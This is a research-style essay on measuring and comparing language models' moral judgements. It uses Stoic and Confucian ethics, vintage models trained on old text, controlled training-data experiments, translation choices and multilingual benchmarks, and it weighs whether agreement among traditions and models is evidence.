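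To prepare the task, the researchers had both models complete twelve sentences with a one-word verdict and a reason. One sentence was about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough to support them. The models gave opposing verdicts on ten of the twelve. For example, Talkie's verdict on hitting a misbehaving child was "justifiable", and its verdict on interracial marriage was "unsuccessful". The researchers had chosen contested topics, including some on which public opinion has changed most, so the models' verdicts would probably conflict less often on moral questions in general.

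Opinion polls can check only part of this. Eight of the sentences come from questions Gallup first asked between 1936 and 1969, and Talkie matched the majority on five of them. Random guessing would match at least five of eight 36% of the time. Leaving out abortion, because the 1962 poll was about a specific case, makes the result five of seven, which is still weak evidence. All the polls were also taken after Talkie's data ends, some of them decades later. The other four sentences come from a survey that began in 1972, and Yakura and colleagues did not compare those with polls.

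Even a good poll from 1930 would be an imperfect check, because published writers were not typical of the public and disagreed with one another. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to answer as, say, an American fashion writer of the 1870s, warns that models trained on old text may still struggle to speak from any specific point of view.

Yakura and colleagues had Talkie complete each prompt 25 times. The reasons almost never repeated, but the verdict usually leaned one way, except on euthanasia and physical punishment. So Talkie wasn't reproducing a stored sentence, though it could still have stored the verdict and generated a new reason each time.

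It is also unclear how much of this reflects Talkie's old texts alone. Yakura and colleagues write in one appendix that the model had no instruction tuning, but in another that participants used the tuned version, which Claude's ratings had helped shape.

### An experiment with four training sets

All the vintage models are trained only on text from before a cutoff date. To test whether a model can reach a Stoic conclusion without being trained on the Stoics, researchers would have to remove Stoic texts from the training data and keep the rest. No published experiment appears to have withheld an ethical tradition from a model's training and then tested whether the model reached that tradition's conclusions.

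Yakura and colleagues propose something similar for history. They would train two versions of Talkie further, towards 1950, one with material about the Second World War and one without. They point out that nearly all text from the period refers to the war, so researchers would have to construct the corpus without the war instead of filtering an existing one. There is also evidence that adding text on a theme can change a model's conduct. *Helpfulness Hurts* cites a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues in which pretraining data about aligned behaviour reduced a misalignment score from 45% to 9%.

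An experiment on Stoicism and Confucianism would need four training sets. The tester would first remove every Stoic and Confucian work, and all discussion of them, from a large corpus. The tester would then add the texts of both traditions back to one set, only the Stoic texts to the second, only the Confucian texts to the third, and neither to the fourth. Travel writing or natural history from the same periods would replace the missing texts to keep all four sets the same size.

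The choice of conclusion matters because a model that had never encountered Stoicism could still learn from letters and novels to give sensible advice to the woman who lost a promotion. Epictetus's more distinctive claim is that losing the promotion did her no harm, and that only her own bad choices could harm her. Most people would say that losing the promotion did harm her, and that if she had deceived a friend, the friend would be the one harmed.

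This gives a measure that works even for a model that can only continue text. For each case, the tester computes

L = log p("she has come to harm") − log p("she has come to no harm")

and then subtracts L for the lost promotion from L for the deceived friend. The difference is positive if the model leans towards Epictetus and negative if it leans towards common opinion. A general preference for either ending cancels out. The tester would write a few hundred such pairs and count how many give a positive difference.

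| Models that reach the Stoic conclusion | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Both traditions, Stoic only | The models need the Stoic texts, whether they recall the conclusion or apply a pattern learned from them |
| All four | Models can derive the conclusion without either tradition, provided that nothing leaked in and no other author taught it |
| Both traditions, Stoic only, Confucian only | Confucian texts contain enough to lead to the Stoic conclusion |
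| Both traditions only | The conclusion depends on combining the two, or on the total amount of ethical text |
| None | The models are too weak, or the test doesn't work |

Suppose, more realistically, that the shares of positive differences were 74% for models trained on both traditions, 71% for the Stoics only, 38% for the Confucians only and 35% for neither. The average effect of the Stoic texts would be ½[(74 − 38) + (71 − 35)] = 36 points, and that of the Confucian texts ½[(74 − 71) + (38 − 35)] = 3 points. Two models trained on the same data also differ a little. If this variation had a standard deviation of 5 points, the 36-point estimate would have a standard error of about 3 points with three training runs per set.

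The same design could test Confucius's verdict on the sheep. Many people would accept that a son might keep quiet about his father, so the verdict's distinctive claim is that keeping quiet is what makes him upright.

Each of Liu's small models took about four hours to train on a single processor, so twelve of that size would take two days. But it is unclear whether models that small can reason about anything. Lüshi-1840, which is three times larger, scored 34.1% on a test of classical Chinese where guessing would score 25%. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% on a set of hard school science questions with four options. If a model like these failed to reach the Stoic conclusion without the Stoic texts, it might be because the model can't reason well about anything.

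The model trained on both traditions is only a partial safeguard, because it could succeed by recall. A better check would be to withhold from the training data something that a weak reasoner should be able to work out, such as the scoring rules of a simple card game, and see whether the models can work it out.

Removing the texts is harder still, because deleting every page that mentions Epictetus would leave the sermons, essays and proverbs that passed on his ideas without his name. A stricter filter could remove anything that resembles Stoic advice, but it would also remove ordinary observations about luck, effort and disappointment, which a model would need in order to derive the position. A model that reaches the position after light filtering may therefore have learned it from the remaining texts, while one that fails after heavy filtering may have lacked the necessary premises. Testers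 could try several strengths of filter and see whether the conclusion disappears gradually or all at once, though neither result would establish whether the model had reasoned or recalled.

### Epictetus in Chinese

Lüshi-1840, which was trained on old Chinese books, may not work as a ready-made example of a model trained on Confucian texts but not Stoic ones, because Chinese readers had a version of Epictetus more than two centuries before 1840.

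Matteo Ricci, an Italian Jesuit missionary, adapted the Enchiridion into Chinese as *Ershiwu yan*, or *Twenty-Five Sayings*. A standard handbook, quoted in the Ricci Institute Library's catalogue entries (*Epictetus. Enchiridion (Manual)--Translations into Chinese*), calls it "basically a translation" from a Latin version, with some additions. A postscript by the scholar Xu Guangqi dates part of the manuscript to 1599–1600, when Ricci was in Nanjing. The preface is from 1604, and *Epictetus in the Forbidden City* (Tommasi, 2020) dates publication to 1605.

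A filter that looked for Greek names would probably miss Ricci's Chinese adaptation of the Enchiridion. Tommasi explains that Ricci replaced athletic games, gladiators and figures from myth with Chinese examples, and left out ideas that conflicted with Christian teaching. Zheng (2012), in *Transcultural Communication and Textual Construction in Translation*, describes the result as a mixture of Stoic, Confucian and Christian thought. Some of the Christian element may be older than Ricci, since *中譯第一本歐洲宗教經典*, a study of his sources, finds it likely that he drew on at least one of three Christianised versions of the Enchiridion from antiquity.

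The scholar Wang Kentang also copied fourteen of the sayings into his published notebook, under the title *Jinyan* and with some of the wording changed. Someone who deleted Ricci's book from a corpus could easily leave Wang's copy in. Liu plans to release the list of Lüshi's books, which would let a tester look for both.

Even without Ricci, a Chinese corpus contains something close to the Stoic distinction. The *Mencius* (7A3) separates things within us, which we get by seeking them, from things outside us, which we get only if fate allows. A model trained only on Confucian texts might therefore reach part of Epictetus's position by recalling Mencius.

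Confucian texts also reached English readers. *The Morals of Confucius* appeared in English in 1691 and Legge's translation of the Analects in 1861, so the English vintage models were almost certainly trained on some Confucius. No date or language cleanly separates the two traditions, so researchers would have to select the training texts one by one for a usable experiment.

### Adding ethical text late in training

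Adding ethical text to an existing model is much easier than removing it. Khan and colleagues added Stoic passages, but their models' training data already included plenty about Stoicism. The compassion study in *Helpfulness Hurts* (June 2026) provides more evidence on whether such an addition lasts.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They then trained copies of this model further on either general helpful answers or computer code. Some copies learned from 5,000 sample answers, and others by reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts. Another language model graded the copies' answers to 30 English questions about animals on points such as whether an answer acknowledged that animals can feel.

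| Further training | Compassion score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 60.2% |
| Sample answers, code | 65.2% |
| Sample answers, helpfulness | 35.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, code | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, helpfulness | 15.4% |

One question came from a rancher who was thinking of culling wild horses. The model trained on helpful answers recommended culling and fencing, and gave a budget for shooting from the air. The model trained on code also presented culling as an option, but it raised the ethical problem and suggested fertility control and rehoming.

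*Helpfulness Hurts* concludes that training for helpfulness displaces values learned earlier, but the model may just have become worse at answering questions. Its score on control questions fell from 56% to 22% after training on helpful answers, while the code-trained model scored 78%. The reinforcement learning results are harder to compare because the two versions used different reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Without a third subject for comparison, such as mathematics, readers also can't tell whether helpfulness training is unusually harmful or code training is unusually harmless.

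All the copies started from the compassion-trained model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the initial 60.2% came from the 3,000 texts. Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B might have scored nearly as well. Testing this would require giving the same further training to a model that had never seen those texts.

The wider claim that helpfulness training damages moral reasoning in English looks less secure than the result on animals. On 67 English questions about moral uncertainty, the code-trained model scored 71.9% and the helpfulness-trained model 46.4%. But when the researchers ran the English questions again as part of a set in three languages, the gap was only 2.8 points, which could easily be chance. The gap in compassion towards animals persisted in languages other than English, where the code-trained model scored 48.6% and the helpfulness-trained model 22.9%, although all the further training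 was in English.

### Before and after post-training

If later training can weaken a value this much, a finished assistant doesn't reliably show what its earlier training taught it. Comparing a model before and after post-training helps to separate the effects of earlier training from those of post-training. If the pretrained model already favours the Stoic conclusion, post-training didn't create that preference. If only the assistant favours it, post-training either taught the conclusion or made the model choose it from several it could already have written.

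The comparison can't separate recall from derivation because both versions of the model had the same pretraining. Pretraining could give a model both a memorized line of Epictetus and the ability to reason about loss, and both could remain after post-training.

Pretrained models also pose a practical difficulty, because they tend to continue a question instead of answering it. Giving both versions the same sentence to complete, as Yakura and colleagues did with Talkie and GPT-5.5, avoids most of this problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* uses another method, an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, which looks for the set of moral labels that fit together best according to the model itself.

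Comparisons of internal activity also need care. Yu and colleagues measured how well a model separated moral concerns before and after post-training, using the layer where the pretrained version separated each concern best. The lower score they found after post-training in Qwen2.5-7B could therefore mean that the separation had moved to another layer rather than disappeared.

Results in English may not carry over to other languages. Farid and colleagues found that documents matching OLMo's Russian answers came from later stages of training much more often than documents matching its English answers. They suggest that there may be too little pretraining data in some languages to supply matches.

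The four-set experiment should therefore give all its models the same post-training and test them both before and after it. Suppose the Stoic texts raised the share of Stoic conclusions by 36 percentage points before post-training but only 5 points afterwards. Someone who tested only the post-trained models would conclude that training on the Stoic texts had made almost no difference.

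## Comparing ethical traditions through a language model

Nobody has yet trained models on data that differs only in which ethical tradition it covers. Researchers who want to compare Stoicism with Confucianism therefore have to use a model trained on texts about both. They usually ask the model to answer a question as a Stoic, then to answer it again as a Confucian, and score how similar the two answers are.

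### From the ancient text to the similarity score

In an invented example, a tester asks a model whether a son should report his father for keeping a stray sheep. The model's Confucian answer is that the son should keep quiet and gently persuade his father to return the animal. Its Stoic answer is that the son can't control his father's conduct but should fulfil his own role as a son well and talk to his father calmly. A second model rates the two answers 0.8 out of 1 for similarity, and the tester concludes that the two traditions largely agree about family duty.

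That number depends on much more than the two traditions. Neither "Stoic" nor "Confucian" refers to a single author. The *Xunzi*, a Confucian work of the third century BCE, has a chapter (the Chinese Text Project's *Way of the Son*) that tells sons to follow what is right rather than their father, and says that a filial son disobeys when obedience would endanger or disgrace his parents. A model could answer "as a Confucian" from this chapter or from Analects 13.18, and the prompt doesn't specify which.

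Models also learn these texts through translations, commentary and popular summaries. The LitCharts study guide to *The Analects* reduces the sheep passage to the lesson that loyalty to one's parents matters more than honesty. That lesson is short and easy to memorize, but some specialists think it misreads Confucius.

Post-training then affects both answers. In the example, both recommend a calm talk with the father. This might reflect the traditions, since Confucius tells children to object gently, but assistants recommend calm talks to nearly everyone. The tester can check by asking the question without naming a tradition. If that answer also recommends a talk, that part of the similarity is not evidence of shared doctrine.

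The judge also needs a baseline, because even unrelated texts can get fairly high similarity scores, as the MORPH-1K lists did. The tester should therefore have the model answer as Han Fei, who sided with the state's interest in having crimes reported. If that answer has a similarity of 0.78 to the Stoic one, the Confucian answer's 0.8 means very little.

### How a translation can create agreement or difference

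The Stoic term *apatheia* literally means "without passions" (*pathē*). *What Is Stoic Apatheia?*, an explainer for general readers from What Is Stoicism, defines it as "equanimity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* uses the same English word for a passage in the *Mencius* (2A2) about a heart undisturbed by the prospect of fame and success. A model working in English could easily report that both traditions teach equanimity.

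The two ideals rest on different reasons. *Stoic Apatheia Reconsidered* (Shogry, 2026) sets out the standard argument for *apatheia* before reconsidering it. In this argument, every passion includes a false belief that its object is good or bad. Progress towards virtue means replacing false beliefs with knowledge, and anyone making progress must therefore avoid passions altogether. Mencius instead connects the undisturbed heart with cultivating *qi*, or vital energy, through upright conduct. He also treats compassion for a child about to fall into a well as a natural beginning of virtue, whereas the Stoics classed pity as a passion.

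Translating *pathē* as "emotions" exaggerates the contrast by making the Stoics seem to want people to feel nothing. Brad Inwood, a scholar of Stoicism quoted by Donald Robertson, says the passions are a narrower group of states that are pathological by definition. The Stoics also disagreed among themselves. According to a lecture in the Gifford Archives, Chrysippus's ideal was freedom from all emotion except a few good kinds that only a sage could have, while Zeno's was narrower.

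Translators often render *ren*, the central Confucian virtue, as "humanity", which can mean either a virtue or the human race. A sentence such as "both traditions are founded on humanity" may therefore link a Confucian virtue to the Stoic idea of a worldwide human community only through the shared English word.

The grammar around *ren* in Analects 1.2 also matters. In the traditional reading, respect for parents and elder brothers is the root of *ren*. Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, prefers a later reading favoured by Zhu Xi and other Neo-Confucians, in which people begin to *practise* *ren* through such respect. This leaves more room for a concern for everyone that doesn't derive from family love, so it brings Confucius closer to the Stoics.

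Translations of the sheep passage differ about the facts. In Legge's translation, quoted in Warp, Weft, and Way's *Filial Piety, Fathers & Sons Revisited*, the Duke of She describes a group of people who will testify if their father has stolen a sheep. Charles Muller's translation, which Pan gives to students in *Your Honor, I am Innocent*, also describes what such men would do. In the online translation *論語 Lun Yu, the Analects of Confucius*, the Duke describes one man, nicknamed "Straightbody", who has already given evidence against his father. Classical Chinese doesn't mark number or tense, so translators have to choose both.

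Translators also choose different words for *zhi*, including "upright", "straight" and, in Muller's version, "righteous". "Righteous" is risky because "righteousness" is also the usual translation of *yi*, a separate term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Translating and Interpreting Chinese Philosophy* (2015) would translate *yi* as "morality". It argues that rival schools each put their own modifier in front of the word, so one defended a morality of ritual and another a morality of benefit. Standard translations turn these phrases into pairs of separate things, such as ritual *and* righteousness, which makes a dispute about morality look like a difference in vocabulary.

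For more than twenty years, specialists have debated what *zhi* means in the sheep passage. Huang describes how critics, beginning with Liu Qingping, take it to mean honesty or impartiality and accuse Confucius of putting family above it. Defenders such as Guo Qiyong take it to mean the son's genuine love for his father. In *The Case of the Upright Man in the Analects*, Sun (2023) similarly distinguishes a moral reading from a psychological one.

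Huang himself argues that being *zhi* means straightening what is crooked. The son should make his father upright by objecting to the theft, and his father is more likely to listen if the son hasn't exposed him. On this reading, Confucius and the Duke mean much the same thing by *zhi* and disagree only about which act best expresses it. Huang supports this with the *Mencius* and an early history, but also with a commentator who wrote about fifteen centuries after Confucius.

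So a prompt that translates *zhi* as "honest" presents the case as a conflict between honesty and family, while one that follows Huang removes most of the conflict. The tester's choice of word then decides much of what the comparison was supposed to find out.

### Do the traditions have a common measure?

Better translations might not be enough to compare Chinese and Western ethics, because some philosophers doubt that the two can be measured against each other at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on comparative philosophy separates several versions of this doubt. Samuel Fleischacker thinks that we sometimes understand another culture just well enough to know that we don't understand it, because that culture's interests determine what it counts as knowledge. Alasdair MacIntyre imagines people who grow up in one tradition and later join another. They may understand both, including the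 parts that can't be translated from one to the other, and still lack a common standard for deciding which is right.

Wang (2018), in *Incommensurability and Comparative Philosophy*, traces the difficulty to what each tradition takes for granted. For example, Western philosophy often treats a person as a separate self, while Chinese philosophy often treats a person as defined by their relationships. Wang argues that even people who know both languages communicate only partially when such assumptions conflict. They can still compare the assumptions, as long as they first make their own explicit.

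Defenders of comparison often start from Donald Davidson's account of interpretation. On this account, we identify what a belief is about by placing it among the person's other beliefs, and we can't do that if we take nearly all of those to be false. David Cooper concludes that we can recognise a belief as moral only if it concerns things like welfare, suffering and the good life. But this doesn't tell us how much agreement to expect. Many cultures value gratitude to parents, but the weight one of Confucius's students gave it is unfamiliar. Close to death, he showed his disciples his hands and feet as proof that he had kept his body whole for his parents' sake.

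Other defenders work case by case. Erin Cline finds a concept of justice in the Analects although the text has no equivalent word. Aaron Stalnaker compares Augustine with Xunzi through "bridge concepts", such as human nature, that are broad enough to fit both thinkers. The scholar then works out what each concept means for each thinker. Stalnaker's approach seems the most promising for work with models, because it requires the scholar to say where two traditions mean different things by the same word.

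A model trained on both Stoic and Confucian texts might resemble MacIntyre's bilinguals, or it might equally have blended the traditions into one set of ideas expressed in two vocabularies. The studies of models in several languages are relevant, although none was designed to compare Stoics with Confucians.

### When the prompt changes language

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models on moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated two sets of questions from English and one from Chinese. A fourth set had separate human judgements from speakers of each language. The researchers asked the models to reason step by step in the language of the prompt and scored the verdicts by F1.

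On the fourth set, the models matched English speakers' judgements best, with a score of 0.75. They scored 0.63 for Spanish, 0.62 for Chinese, 0.57 for Russian, 0.47 for Arabic and 0.32 for Hindi. Even on the questions from China, where Chinese people's answers were the standard, the models did best in Russian (0.51) and slightly better in English than in Chinese.

The reasons varied less than the verdicts. One of the models, Qwen3.5 27B, explained its verdicts, and Llama 3.3 70B scored those explanations against ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism came first in every language except Hindi, with 38% to 56% of the total. In Hindi, deontology came first with 38%. The explanations in Chinese didn't clearly emphasize harmony or the community, although research on Chinese speakers might lead one to expect that they would.

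Farid and colleagues also checked whether the values of the people who judged each dilemma predicted the models' choices. Concern for care was not a significant predictor in any language, and none of the values were significant predictors in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. They conclude that changing the language changes a model's judgements without giving it the moral outlook of the people who speak that language.

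The evidence supports the negative half of this claim better than the idea of a shared way of reasoning. The convergence comes from one model and one judge, which could only identify frameworks on its list. An expert checked 40 of the judge's ratings and found that its average error was twice as large in Hindi (0.14) as in English (0.07), which makes the Hindi exception less certain. The low scores in Hindi and Arabic may also reflect weaker command of those languages, in which case the differences in verdicts aren't moral ones.

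Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, told 14 models to play a teacher and gave them 88 dilemmas from school life in English and Chinese. One type of dilemma sets a student's confidence against the school's rules. Nine experts assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's three levels of moral development, which group the six stages described earlier. The levels are 1 (reward and punishment), 2 (social expectations) and 3 (general principles), and the table shows the average level for seven of the models.

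| Model | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.97 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.00 | 2.93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.99 | 2.84 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.74 | 2.72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| Claude 3.7 | 2.76 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.75 | 2.64 |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gains in Chinese to cultural norms in the models' training data, noting that Chinese-made models gained most. But oddly, five models gained between 0.85 and 0.95 while the other nine changed by no more than 0.13, and Chinese developers made seven of those nine. One of the seven is Qwen2.5 32B, even though a larger and a smaller Qwen2.5 model were both among the five that gained. DeepSeek V3 and QwQ 32B also scored exactly 2.00 in English on all five types of dilemma, and one version of Qwen3 has the same score in both languages for every type, which looks like a copying error. I would want to see the ratings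 repeated before drawing any conclusions about culture from them.

Training might help where changing the language doesn't. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, first adapted English moral dilemmas to five other languages instead of just translating them. In the Korean version, for instance, a story about Amazon could become one about the Korean company Naver. Including the English originals, the benchmark has 1,852 situations. Each comes with descriptions of characters, and the model has to judge from a character's point of view.

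In this method, the model picks the most relevant of 37 "grounds", such as deontology or care for particular relationships, and then reasons from them in the user's language. Prompting small models this way did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues therefore had each model answer thousands of synthetic dilemmas, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and trained the model on it. This raised the average F1 of three models by 3.7 points out of 100. It also made one of them, Qwen3 4B, far more likely to reason in the user's language.

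The gain doesn't show that the models moved closer to any culture's morality, because the correct answer depends on the values in the character description. Lee and colleagues argue that the most useful grounds fit each culture. Contractarianism helped a good deal in Korean and Chinese, and they connect this with mutual obligation in Confucianism. That connection is a stretch, and so loose that almost any result could have been made to fit, because the Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts the Confucian idea of the state as a large family with Western theories that base it on a contract.

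Their other results are evidence against a cultural explanation. Training in Korean improved Hindi by 2.1 points, and training in Hindi improved Korean by the same amount. Both languages put the verb last. Between Korean and Chinese, which share a Confucian heritage, the effects were +0.8 and −0.4. The differences are small, but they are another reason for a tester not to treat a prompt in Chinese as a request for a Chinese point of view.

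### Speaking from a particular time

Asking a model to answer as Epictetus or Mencius also requires it to leave out what people learned or came to believe later. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether a model could do this for a much more recent period. They gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905–1914 and told it to continue them in the same style. Another model, which they had trained to date prose, then estimated when each continuation was written.

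The estimates for GPT-4o peaked in the twenty-first century. The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far these estimates differed from those for authentic prose. The divergence was 0.310 when the prompt had one sample passage and 0.350 when it had twenty, so more examples didn't help. It was 0.006 for a small vintage model and 0.002 for GPT-4o mini after fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages.

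People were harder to fool. The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that readers now understand differently, such as the disease beriberi, which many writers at the time blamed on a fungus. Experts saw four unlabelled answers to the same question and tried to pick the authentic one.

| Source of the answer | How often experts picked it |
| --- | --- |
| Book from 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
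| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% |

Those models are now old. *Chronologic*, a benchmark that Underwood and others released in September 2026, has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. In the hardest part, a model writes a passage or a line of dialogue for a given context, and Claude Sonnet 5 compares it with authentic answers and wrong ones. The researchers set the scale so that an authentic answer averages 90. GPT-4o scored 26.0, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4.

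Recent models can imitate a period fairly well, but they overdo it. They put "thee" and "thou" into novels where nobody would have said them, and make female characters too pious. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong contexts, and its score on the writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The right context helped, but the model got about four-fifths of its score without it.

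An ancient philosopher is a harder case. *Chronologic* avoided famous authors so that models would be unlikely to have stored the answers. With Epictetus and Mencius, a model may have stored every surviving line, and when it goes beyond them, there is no authentic answer to compare with its own. Neither man wrote in English, so a convincing "Epictetus" in English mostly sounds like his translators. Exaggeration would also distort a comparison, because a Stoic who scorns all feeling and a Confucian who always defers to his father will seem further apart than they are in the texts.

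Newly excavated manuscripts might make a real test possible for early Confucianism. Archaeologists in China still find bamboo texts from around Mencius's time. If one of these texts was first published after a model's training data ended, a tester could ask the model what an early Confucian thinker would say about the text's subject and compare the answer with the text.

The swapped-context experiment is easier to adapt. A tester could take twenty questions that Mencius discusses, ask the model to answer half as Mencius and half as Epictetus, and have specialists match the answers to the passages in the *Mencius*. If the answers given as Epictetus matched nearly as well, the model would be giving much the same moral advice under both names.

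### Separating the name from the language

When a model gives a Confucian answer to a Chinese prompt that names Confucianism, the tester can't tell whether the name or the language produced the answer. A factorial design can separate the two effects by testing every combination of named tradition and prompt language.

The tester writes a short story in classical Chinese in which two fathers have each kept a neighbour's stray goat. One son tells the magistrate and the other keeps quiet. Human translators put the story into modern Chinese and English. The model chooses A or B to say which son is *zhi*, so no judge has to interpret its answer. Half the prompts ask how a Confucian would answer, and the other half ask how a wise person of the time would. Both versions ask for somebody else's view, so they differ mainly in whether they name Confucianism.

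*Zhi* needs several translations. The tester could use "upright", "righteous", "straight" and "honest" in English, and *zhengzhi* (upright), *tanshuai* (frank), *gongzheng* (impartial) and *chengshi* (honest) in modern Chinese. With the one classical version, there are nine wordings. Using each wording in two kinds of question, with the options in two orders, gives 36 prompts. Running each prompt 50 times gives 1,800 answers. The table shows invented results, averaged over the translations.

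| Share choosing the son who keeps quiet | No tradition named | Confucian named | Effect of the name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Modern Chinese | 42% | 82% | 40 points |
| Classical Chinese | 70% | 88% | 18 points |

Including the word "Confucian" in the prompt adds 36 points on average. Without it, the figure is 12 points higher in modern Chinese than in English, and 40 points higher in classical Chinese. With it, those differences shrink to 2 and 8 points. So language makes little difference once the prompt says "Confucian", and the word adds much less in classical Chinese than in English.

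Part of that difference arises because a share of 70% can't rise by 50 points. Odds don't have this limit, and naming the tradition multiplies the odds of choosing the quiet son by about 9 in English and about 3 in classical Chinese, so a real difference remains. The most likely explanation is that classical Chinese already suggests Confucius to the model, much as the name does.

The model might also have recognised the sheep passage in the story about goats. To check, the tester could add a story in classical Chinese that resembles no famous text, such as the one about the mother who sells short measures of rice. If the model still favours silence in classical Chinese, the language has an effect that doesn't depend on the famous passage.

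The 12-point gap between English and modern Chinese is harder to interpret because results also vary between translations within a language. Suppose the four English translations gave 34%, 30%, 38% and 18%, with "honest" the lowest. Their average is 30% and their standard deviation is 8.6 points, so the standard error of the average is 8.6/√4 = 4.3 points. If the modern Chinese translations vary as much, the gap has a standard error of about 6.1 points and a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 27 points.

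It could therefore be zero. Running each prompt a thousand times wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from having only four translations in each language. With a single translation, a tester would have seen a precise difference between English and Chinese that might really have been a difference between "honest" and *zhengzhi*. The classical figure has a related weakness, because the tester has only one word for *zhi* and can't measure how much the result depends on it.

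A Stoic version would replace classical Chinese with ancient Greek and *zhi* with *apatheia*. Running both versions would show whether the two names still lead a model to different answers when the language stays the same.

### Finding passages for scholars to check

Models are more useful in comparative philosophy for finding material than for delivering a verdict. A scholar could ask a model where Epictetus and the early Confucians discuss going unrecognized. A good answer would include the opening of the *Enchiridion*, where Epictetus lists reputation among the things beyond our power, and *Analects* 1.1, where the noble person doesn't resent being overlooked. It might also include the passage in the *Mencius* about the undisturbed heart.

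The scholar then has to check that each passage exists and read it in the original, since models can invent quotations, as a small model did with a line by Lucretius. It also helps to ask for passages that count against the parallel, because a model asked for similarities will usually supply them. Wang's proposal suggests also asking the model to list what each passage assumes about the self or what is good. Mistakes in such a list do little harm if a specialist uses it only to decide what to read next.

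This can find parallels that a specialist in one tradition would have missed. But it can't show that Epictetus and Mencius meant the same thing, or that either knew of the other's ideas. A model also can't settle what *zhi* means just because it was trained on more commentary than any scholar has read. If it gives "honest" rather than Huang's "straightening the crooked", that may only be because so many study guides have repeated "honest".

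## Whether agreement between traditions and models is evidence

Suppose a scholar has checked the passages that a model found, and is satisfied that Epictetus and the early Confucians both advise people not to resent being overlooked. It is tempting to treat this as a reason to think the advice is right, and to count the model's own agreement as one more reason. The argument goes like this:

1. The Stoics and the Confucians reached this view separately.
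2. When people reach a view independently, their agreement is evidence that it is right.
3. A language model endorses the view too.
4. The model's endorsement is therefore additional evidence.

Anyone can check whether a model endorses the view by asking it in several wordings. The other steps need more work.

### The same view, reached separately

Nothing suggests that Epictetus knew of Confucius, and Ricci's Chinese version of the *Enchiridion* came about 1,500 years too late to explain any original agreement between the Stoics and the Confucians. It is less clear that the two schools reached the same view of reputation. Epictetus holds that reputation is beyond our power, so losing it does us no harm. Confucius (Analects 4.14) tells people not to worry about going unrecognised but to try to deserve recognition, which allows that recognition may be worth having.

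*Consensus Gentium* (Kelly, 2011) discusses the same problem in the old argument that God probably exists because most people believe in God. If the word "God" stands for a description, Muslims and Christians who describe God very differently might not share the belief that God exists. The two ancient schools do share their advice, so their agreement supports that advice much more than it supports either school's theory.

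Traditions can also seem to agree because of how the questions were selected. If two traditions took sides at random on a hundred yes-or-no questions, they would agree on about fifty. Someone looking for parallels would find plenty, and could overlook disagreements such as the one between the Stoics and Confucians about pity. A fair comparison would choose the questions before looking up the answers.

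### What independent agreement is worth

Kelly treats the step from agreement to truth as an inference to the best explanation. If ten people do a difficult sum separately and all get 138, the best explanation is that 138 is correct, because people who make mistakes usually make different ones. If nine of them copied from the tenth, copying explains the agreement, and according to Kelly the number of people who agree no longer matters.

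To put figures on this, suppose the advice has a 0.5 chance of being right before we consult anyone, and that each tradition is right about such questions 70% of the time. If the traditions are independent, both endorse the advice with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if it is right and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it is wrong. The chance that it is right, given that both endorse it, is

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84

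Suppose the second tradition copies the first 80% of the time and otherwise judges independently. Both then endorse the advice with probability 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.658 if it is right and 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.258 if it is wrong. The probability that the advice is right, given that both endorse it, is therefore 0.658 / (0.658 + 0.258), or about 0.72.

| Who endorses the advice | Chance that it is right |
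| --- | --- |
| One tradition | 0.70 |
| Two, the second always copying the first | 0.70 |
| Two, the second copying 80% of the time | 0.72 |
| Two, independent | 0.84 |

The 70% figure is invented, and nobody could measure the real one without already knowing the right answers in ethics. If traditions did no better than chance, their agreement would not be evidence, however independent they were. Writers in many traditions accepted slavery, so widespread agreement can be wrong.

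Traditions can also share a source of error without any contact. Kelly imagines a world in which everyone is born believing in God because the belief helped their ancestors survive. Their agreement would be poor evidence that God exists, since the survival benefit would explain it either way. Something similar may be true of the advice about being overlooked. Epictetus and Confucius both taught in societies where powerful men handed out offices, and many ambitious pupils must have been disappointed. Telling them not to mind would have comforted them and suited their rulers, whether or not the advice was right. This explanation is speculative, but Kelly points out that a plausible rival explanation weakens the evidence even before anyone shows that it is correct.

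"Independent" therefore has to mean more than "not in contact". In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four senses of the word and argue that the one that applies depends on what causes people's opinions, including any evidence they share.

### A model that has read both sides

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* offers a test that suits language models well. An opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions we already knew. In one example, a student named Dawn asks three reliable friends for their answers to a logic problem and adopts the most popular one. Dawn may be more reliable than any of her friends, but once we know their answers, we learn nothing new from hers.

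A language model trained on Stoic and Confucian texts can teach what Epictetus and Confucius taught to someone who has read neither. But a reader who already knows both shouldn't count the model's agreement as a third source of evidence, unless that agreement depends on something besides the text it was trained on.

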